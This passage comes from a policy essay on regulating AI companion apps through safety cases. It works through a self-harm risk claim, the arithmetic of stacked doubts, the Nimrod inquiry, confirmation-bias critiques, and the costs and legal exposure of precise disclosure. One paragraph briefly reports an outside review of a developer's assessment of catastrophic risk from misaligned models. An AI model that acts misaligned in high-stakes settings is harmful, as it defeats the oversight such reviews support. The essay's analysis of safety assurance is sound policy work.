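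Transparency Coalition.AI and the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy supported the bill's independent audits. The Civil Justice Association of California replied that auditors need clear standards, and that even career researchers have not reached firm conclusions about technology's effects on children. It added that audits under the Digital Services Act had cost companies millions of dollars. Its point about standards is sound for questions such as whether an app makes teenagers lonelier, but much weaker for crisis conversations, where an auditor could run the same tests on every app and report the results.

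A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned that publishing internal analyses could discourage candour and invite lawsuits. A provider that writes down a 3% failure rate does create evidence against itself. Sending the full analysis to the regulator in confidence and publishing only a few standard rates would reduce the problem but not remove it.

Lorna Woods and William Perrin made the best-known case for a duty of care online. In 2019 they proposed that British law require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, as employers must under workplace safety law. A general duty can cover a danger that no legislator has thought of, such as a chatbot reinforcing a delusion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has opposed a similar duty in a proposed American law on children's online safety because it expects cautious companies to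 censor lawful speech. A companion app provider might block any mention of suicide, even when a teenager is asking for help.

The Chamber's coalition also thought that severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child" was nearly impossible to interpret. The phrase "unreasonable risk" is just as vague. The Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego's law school, objected that children deserve protection from less severe harm too. A regulator could answer much of the complaint about vagueness by setting maximum rates for the failures that auditors can count, including failures to help. For harms harder to measure, the provider would have to explain in writing why the remaining risk was reasonable.

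Fixed rules still make sense for easy precautions such as turning off notifications, because no provider should need a trial before taking them. Disclosure lets outsiders check what a provider claims. But if a provider has followed every rule and published every summary, and its product is still dangerous, only a duty, or a limit with the same effect, obliges it to do more.

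## A worked safety case and the objections to it

No law requires the provider of the example app to write a full safety case, and the provider would have few existing ones to copy. The nearest precedent is a 2022 report from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In *Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare*, Christopher Burr and Rosamund Powell adapted safety cases to digital mental health products, keeping the structure of claims, arguments and evidence but applying it to ethical goals such as fairness. They also held workshops with students, university administrators, regulators, developers and users.

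A companion app provider should copy the workshops, because users and clinicians can name harms that engineers would miss. But the provider also needs a limit on how many people the product may hurt, and a broad ethical goal does not supply one.

### The claim and its premises

Restated as a number of people, the provider's main claim about self-harm could be:

> Over the next three months, the current version of the app will lead fewer than 10 of its 1,000,000 adult users in the United States to kill themselves or injure themselves badly enough to need hospital treatment, when they would not have done so without it.

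The claim still assumes that the underlying model stays the same. It also needs a separate limit for the users most at risk, such as no more than one case among the 10,000 who had told the chatbot about earlier suicide attempts.

Five premises support the claim:

| Premise | Evidence | Strongest defeater | Reply | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider has identified the ways in which the app could lead an adult to self-harm. | A list of hazards from lawsuits, case reports, complaints and interviews with clinicians and users | There is a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. | Reviewers read random unflagged conversations, and an outside team looks for missing hazards. | Whether complaints about this app or its rivals describe a harm that is not on the list |
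| The users are adults, apart from at most 5,000 minors. | Planted accounts, and trials of the age check with real teenagers | Minors who fail the check try again or borrow an adult's face. | The app limits attempts, and the provider makes a separate claim about the minors who get in. | The age check itself, with the regulator's own teenage testers |
| At most 1% of crisis conversations contain a bad reply. | Thousands of varied simulated conversations, then clinicians' ratings of 300 real ones a week | People who only hint at a plan are missing from both. | Clinicians turn missed cases into new tests, and also read conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold. | A random sample that the regulator draws itself, and test conversations that the provider does not know about |
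| Outcomes show no unacceptable harm. | A waiting-list trial with 10,000 adults, and a study in which 1,000 established users take a break | Both studies are far too small to detect nine injuries. | The provider states how large an effect it could have missed, and makes bad replies rare enough to leave a margin. | The raw trial data, and an independent body's analysis of death records |
| Monitoring would catch a failure in time. | Triggers set in advance, planted crises and rehearsals of reversing an update | Managers ignore a trigger, or move it, when growth is at stake. | Someone with no responsibility for growth makes the decision and reports any change of threshold. | The log of every trigger, and the result of a surprise drill |

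### From bad replies to injured people

The hardest step is inferring the number of people injured from the chatbot's replies. The example app has about 19,500 crisis conversations in three months, so a 1% limit allows 195 conversations with a bad reply. The main claim then holds only if no more than about one in 22 of those 195 leads to a serious injury, and if nothing else about the app causes any. Nobody has measured that share. The bad replies would seriously injure about four people if it were one in 50, and about 20 if it were one in ten.

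The waiting-list trial does not fill this gap. If a fifth of the participants dropped out, the trial could detect a rise in monthly suicidal thoughts from 5% to about 6.5%, but it could easily miss a smaller one. Across a million users, a 1.5-point rise would mean 15,000 more people with such thoughts.

The provider can rely less on the unknown share of bad replies that lead to an injury by making bad replies rarer. Clinicians who read 300 crisis conversations a week will have read 3,900 after three months. If none contained a bad reply, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the rate of bad replies at about 0.08%, or 15 in all 19,500 conversations. Even if half of those led to an injury, the total would stay below ten.

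However, that calculation covers only the conversations that the detector finds. Suppose the detector misses 150 of the 1,500 users in crisis each week, and the app answers 10% of those 150 badly because the danger was not detected. That adds 15 bad replies a week, or 195 in three months, none of which the clinicians would see. The provider could have a perfect record in its weekly sample and still reach the 1% limit. It should therefore put much of its effort into the users the detector misses.

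The delay in monitoring also uses up part of the limit. If an update raised the rate of bad replies from 1% to 2%, about 60 extra bad replies would occur before the four-week trigger could take effect. The provider needs to keep the rate well below 1% in ordinary weeks to leave room for them.

The first safety case can rest only on tests, so it should cover a release to a small group, such as 50,000 users. They would have about 75 crisis conversations a week, few enough for clinicians to read every one that the detector finds.

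### A claim about dependence

A claim about emotional dependence would need different evidence. Suppose the provider claims that, within a year, fewer than 1% of users will come to use the app in a way they regret or cannot stop. A chatbot can cause this without a single bad reply, so crisis tests are almost irrelevant. Outcome evidence is much more useful than it is for suicide, because the harm is common enough to measure. The provider could randomly assign users to the current version or to a less warm one without notifications, and would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. The break study would cover people who have used the app for years, and the most relevant behavioural test would check how the chatbot responds when a user says goodbye. The main difficulty is that the provider will probably have changed the app before a year-long trial ends.

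### How doubt accumulates

The argument needs all five premises, and no reviewer will be certain of any of them. Suppose a reviewer has 10% doubt about each, meaning that they think it 90% likely to be true. The probability that at least one premise is false cannot be greater than the sum of the doubts:

P(at least one is false) ≤ 10% + 10% + 10% + 10% + 10% = 50%

The reviewer is 90% confident in each of the five premises, so their confidence that all five are true could be as low as 50%. This happens if no two premises can be false at once. If the doubts are independent, the confidence is 0.9⁵, or 59%. It reaches 90% only if any mistake that made one premise false would make all five false.

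| Doubt about each premise | Guaranteed confidence in all five | Confidence if the doubts are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 95% |
| 2% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 75% | 77% |
| 10% | 50% | 59% |

A safety case can therefore be weak overall even if the provider marks every premise "high confidence". The provider can guarantee 90% confidence that all five premises are true only if its doubt about them averages no more than 2%, which is very little for a premise about human behaviour.

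The doubts will rarely be equal. A reviewer of the example app might have 10% doubt about the list of hazards, 5% about the users' ages, 10% about crisis replies, 40% about outcomes and 5% about monitoring. These add up to 70%, which leaves a guarantee of 30%. Perfect age checks would raise the guarantee to 35%, while halving the doubt about outcomes would raise it to 50%, so the provider should next spend money on reducing the doubt about outcomes.

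Such percentages are judgements, and two careful reviewers may disagree about them. A low total does not mean that the app is probably dangerous, because the main claim can be true even if a premise is false. For example, the provider might have overlooked a hazard that injures nobody in these three months, though the provider would then not have shown that the claim is true. The main claim can also be false when all five premises are true, for example if one bad reply in ten leads to an injury. The reasoning that connects the premises to the claim therefore adds its own doubt.

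### A safety case that missed the fire

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which was supposed to identify such dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

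The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. According to the review's executive summary, which *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "open", including the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately did not tell its customer how many remained open. The defence ministry's team later classed that fire hazard as "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

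A companion app provider could easily make the same assumption after two years with a million users and no confirmed death. That record would be weak evidence, because such deaths are easy to miss.

The Nimrod safety case is a serious objection because, on paper, it had everything a regulator might ask for, including an independent adviser. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep the method. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, he called safety cases "invaluable", but said the military's had become long, obscure documents written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. The crews and engineers who used the Nimrod had no part in writing its safety case, and few knew it existed. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance, much as the accounting firms later did under the Digital Services Act.

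Haddon-Cave recommended short, plain documents in which front-line staff have a major role and the most serious risks get the most attention. For a companion app, the front-line staff are the moderators, the support team and the clinicians who read crisis conversations. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would stop assuming the system was safe. The ministry considered the change and rejected it, according to Feakins and colleagues. It still uses safety cases for military aircraft. The UK government's *MASSC*, a manual on how to write them, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod.

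Two rules would have exposed the Nimrod's problems early, and both would suit companion apps. The provider should list every unresolved hazard on the first page, with the name of the person who accepted it. The reviewer should state which evidence they examined, including how many transcripts they read. Neither rule makes the app safer, and even a much better document can leave open whether the app is safe, as Snap's fifth assessment did. The regulator therefore also has to test the app.

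### Authors who look for agreement

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. Because of confirmation bias, people writing such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence against it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this among her main criticisms, along with the habit of writing the argument after engineers have finished the design.

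Leveson prefers fixed procedures because, as she argued on a mailing list in 2014, a company that must follow one does not choose which information to give the regulator. Her argument is persuasive, and the Vioxx case supports it, since Merck preferred the explanation that cleared its drug. Even researchers who work on safety cases, such as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, accept that confirmation bias is a risk worth considering. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

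Peter Wilkinson replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the British and Australian offshore regimes both rely on the regulator to challenge each case rigorously. He adds that fixed rules have a similar weakness, because they assume that a company that follows them will be safe. Wilkinson was defending regimes he had helped to develop, but he is right that the remedy has to come from someone other than the author of the case.

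For the example app, the regulator could choose a review team, charge the provider for the team's work, and ask the team to write the best possible argument that the main claim is false. The team would have six weeks and access to the product, the test results and the crisis conversations. The provider would then have to answer each new defeater with evidence, a narrower claim or an admission that the problem remains. Whoever decides on the launch would read both the team's argument and the provider's response. A bonus for each defeater that the regulator upholds would encourage the team to search thoroughly, but it might also encourage trivial complaints, so the regulator would have to judge which ones matter.

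If the outside team quickly finds a serious defeater that the provider left off its own list, the regulator has reason to distrust the rest of the document. Leveson's fixed procedures can be part of the same system. Every provider would run a standard set of crisis tests and publish the results, whether or not they helped its argument.

Outside review can be valuable even when it reaches the same conclusion. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. The reason matters for a companion app too. If few people come to harm only because few people in crisis use the app, harm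 will rise when more of them start using it.

The reviewers' access matters as much as their independence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had extensive access for a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A companion app provider would have much less reason to redact its failure rates.

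Companies may also persuade reviewers to soften their findings. When METR (2026) updated its review of an earlier Anthropic report, it published both the original and the new version, with an appendix on the differences. Reviewers of companion apps should do the same.

### Whether the method works

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data do not support it. But he cannot show that safety cases prevented accidents either, because disasters are rare and many other things affect them. He cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, but mixed opinions on whether they improved safety culture. The review covered perceived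 benefits, so it is weak evidence about accidents.

Supporters largely concede the point. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that organisations adopt safety cases because the idea seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. Buhl and colleagues add that most practitioners consider the method effective, but they have invested years in it.

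Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. They reply that a proper safety case requires a company to collect evidence throughout development. The disagreement matters less for a companion app, because its provider can collect plenty of evidence and still not know which gap is the most important. In the example app, the largest gap was the unknown share of bad replies that lead to an injury, and the provider noticed it only when trying to connect the tests to the main claim.

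Staggering the introduction of safety cases for companion apps, as suggested earlier, could show within a year whether the safety cases work, whereas a regulator of oil platforms may wait decades for enough disasters to compare.

### The cost to small providers

In the worked case, two clinicians read each of 300 conversations a week. At 15 minutes per reading, that takes 150 hours a week, or about four full-time staff, not counting any trials. A company with a million users can probably afford this, but one with seven employees cannot. The Vectra review reported one or two cases in which the cost of an offshore safety case might have made continued operation uneconomic.

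The usual answer is to ask for less when the risk is lower. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues note that regulators expect more detail when a system is more critical, more novel or more uncertain. Much of the work also shrinks as the number of users falls. At the example app's rate, an app with 20,000 users would have about 30 crisis conversations a week, and two clinicians could each read all of them in less than eight hours. If they found no bad replies in the 390 conversations from three months, the provider could claim a bad-reply rate below about 0.8%, which meets the 1% limit.

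The trials do not shrink in the same way, because detecting a given effect takes just as many people. Small providers could share a trial of a common design, or cite a trial of a similar app and state the differences as a defeater. They could also leave out risky features. An app with no romantic role play, notifications or long-term memory has fewer hazards to analyse, and its safety case could fit on five pages.

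The limit on bad replies should stay the same for every provider. A person in crisis is no safer because the company is small.

### The penalty for being precise

The main claim openly allows nine people to be killed or seriously injured. A bereaved family's lawyer could read it to a jury. A competitor that wrote only "user safety is our highest priority" would have given the lawyer nothing to quote, even if its app hurt far more people. A cautious legal department will therefore remove the numbers and the defeaters, which are the parts that make a safety case useful.

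A legislature could reduce this problem by barring plaintiffs from using a provider's risk estimates and list of defeaters as admissions of fault. Plaintiffs would keep full access to the conversations, the test results and the record of what the company did. American law has a similar rule for air crashes. In a lawsuit for damages, neither side may use the National Transportation Safety Board's final accident report as evidence, although the investigators' factual findings are available.

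Families would have good reason to object to this protection, because a negligence case often depends on what the company knew. If a provider wrote that its app mishandled people who only hinted at suicide, and then did nothing about it, a court should hear that. The protection should end if the provider ignored one of its own triggers, failed to take a precaution it had promised, or left out a problem it knew about. With those exceptions, a provider would be safer in court if it wrote down a defeater and acted on it than if it kept quiet.

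The regulator can also discourage vagueness by refusing any safety case without a numerical limit. If every provider has to publish a limit, a jury can compare the example app's limit of nine cases with its competitors' limits.
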